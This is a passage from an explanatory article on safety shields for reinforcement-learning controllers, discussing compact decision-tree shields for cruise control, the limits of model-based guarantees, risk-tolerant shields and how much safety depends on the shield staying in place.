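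For cruise control, a third option keeps every safe action. *dtControl 2.0* reports that the full shield takes 987 nodes with ordinary splits but only 11 with tests derived from the physics of driving. The main test covers the case where the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the controlled car accelerates for one step and then brakes too. If the gap stays large enough until both reach their minimum speed, accelerating is safe.

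For example, suppose both cars drive at 10 m/s, with one-second steps and accelerations of +2 or −2 m/s². The model's minimum speed is −6 m/s, so the cars can reverse. During the first second, the gap shrinks by 2 m and the speeds change to 12 and 8 m/s. The car ahead then needs seven seconds to reach its minimum speed, during which the gap shrinks by another 4 × 7 = 28 m. The controlled car needs two seconds more, and the gap shrinks by a final 4 m. The controlled car may therefore accelerate only if the gap exceeds the required distance by at least 34 m. One such test replaces hundreds of thresholds on speed and distance.

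### What the shield can guarantee

An exact tree keeps the shield's guarantee without a new proof, because it allows the same actions as the shield in every state. A tree with one safe action per state also keeps the guarantee if the requirement is only to avoid something. But the guarantee applies only to the model. In the scenario with three lanes and variable speed, Rieder and colleagues trained a driving policy under their shield and still saw a small number of crashes, because the model did not match the simulator exactly.

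Some shields are approximate even for their own model. Brorholt and colleagues estimate where each action can lead by simulating a few starting points per cell, so their shields can miss rare outcomes. They tested the shields in 10,000 runs and found no failures, which puts the failure rate below about 0.05% at 99% confidence. That would not be enough to rule out a failure as rare as the car's emergency, which occurs on 0.05% of trips. They also warn that leaving a variable out of the model can make the shield unsafe.

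Supporters of shielding reply that the model can be simpler than the whole task because it only has to cover what matters for safety. A small tree can also help people find mistakes in the model. Ashok and colleagues noticed in the cruise-control tree that the car slowed even when the vehicle ahead was far away, and they traced this to a bug in the model. They would probably have missed it in a table with about 300,000 rows. But this only works for errors that cause visibly odd behavior, and a tree built from a model that omits ice can look sensible.

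When some risk is unavoidable, a shield that tolerates none may block nearly everything. Designers therefore often allow actions below a risk threshold, as Rieder and colleagues did on the frozen lake, but the risks can still add up over repeated decisions. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both limit the total risk of a trip and leave every safe policy unchanged.

For example, suppose a crash probability of 50% per trip is acceptable, and each trip is equally likely to go through a tunnel or over a bridge. Each route has a shortcut that always ends in a crash. A policy that takes only one of the two shortcuts crashes on half of all trips, which is within the limit. The shield's decisions depend only on the current trip, so it can permit both the tunnel-shortcut policy and the bridge-shortcut policy only by allowing both shortcuts. A third policy could then take the shortcut on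 either route and crash on every trip.

Heck and colleagues propose shields that track the risk already taken. One version assumes the worst about every situation outside the current trip. It is safe, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a shield with no tolerance for risk would allow. Less cautious versions learn from logged or live runs which other actions they can allow without exceeding the risk limit, but they may need a lot of data. Because a shield that tracks risk can allow an action on one trip and block it in the same state on another, a tree could represent it only by testing features of the trip so far as well as the current state.

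### Depending on two parts

The shield must also stay in place. Brorholt and colleagues first trained a policy for the bouncing ball that was penalized only for hitting it. The policy never hit the ball, and all 10,000 test runs failed. A policy trained under the shield hit the ball about 35 times in 120 seconds and had no failures in 10,000 runs. But training under the shield doesn't require a policy to learn which actions are dangerous, because the shield blocks them. If a software update or a sensor fault disables the shield, the policy may be no safer than the car's one-leaf tree. It therefore makes sense to test the performance policy without the shield as well, to see how much safety depends on the shield.

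The designer can replace or retrain the performance policy without computing a new shield, because the shield's guarantee doesn't depend on the policy. With a single tree, any change to improve performance may remove an emergency branch, so the designer has to repeat the whole proof.

It is less clear whether several small trees are easier to understand than one large one. Rieder and colleagues argue that a person usually asks about one situation at a time and can start with the top tree and ask for more detail if necessary. This argument is a good one when the reader is an operator, but weaker when the reader is a reviewer, who has to read every leaf and remember which conditions in the top tree apply to each local tree.

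Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes and left a user study for later. It would be useful to plant the same mistake in a single tree and in a layered version, then compare how often reviewers find it in each. The researchers also plan to produce compact explanations for the states that the trained policy visits most. These would help operators in ordinary driving but could leave out the rare emergencies again. The shield would still block dangerous actions in those emergencies, but the explanation would no longer cover them.
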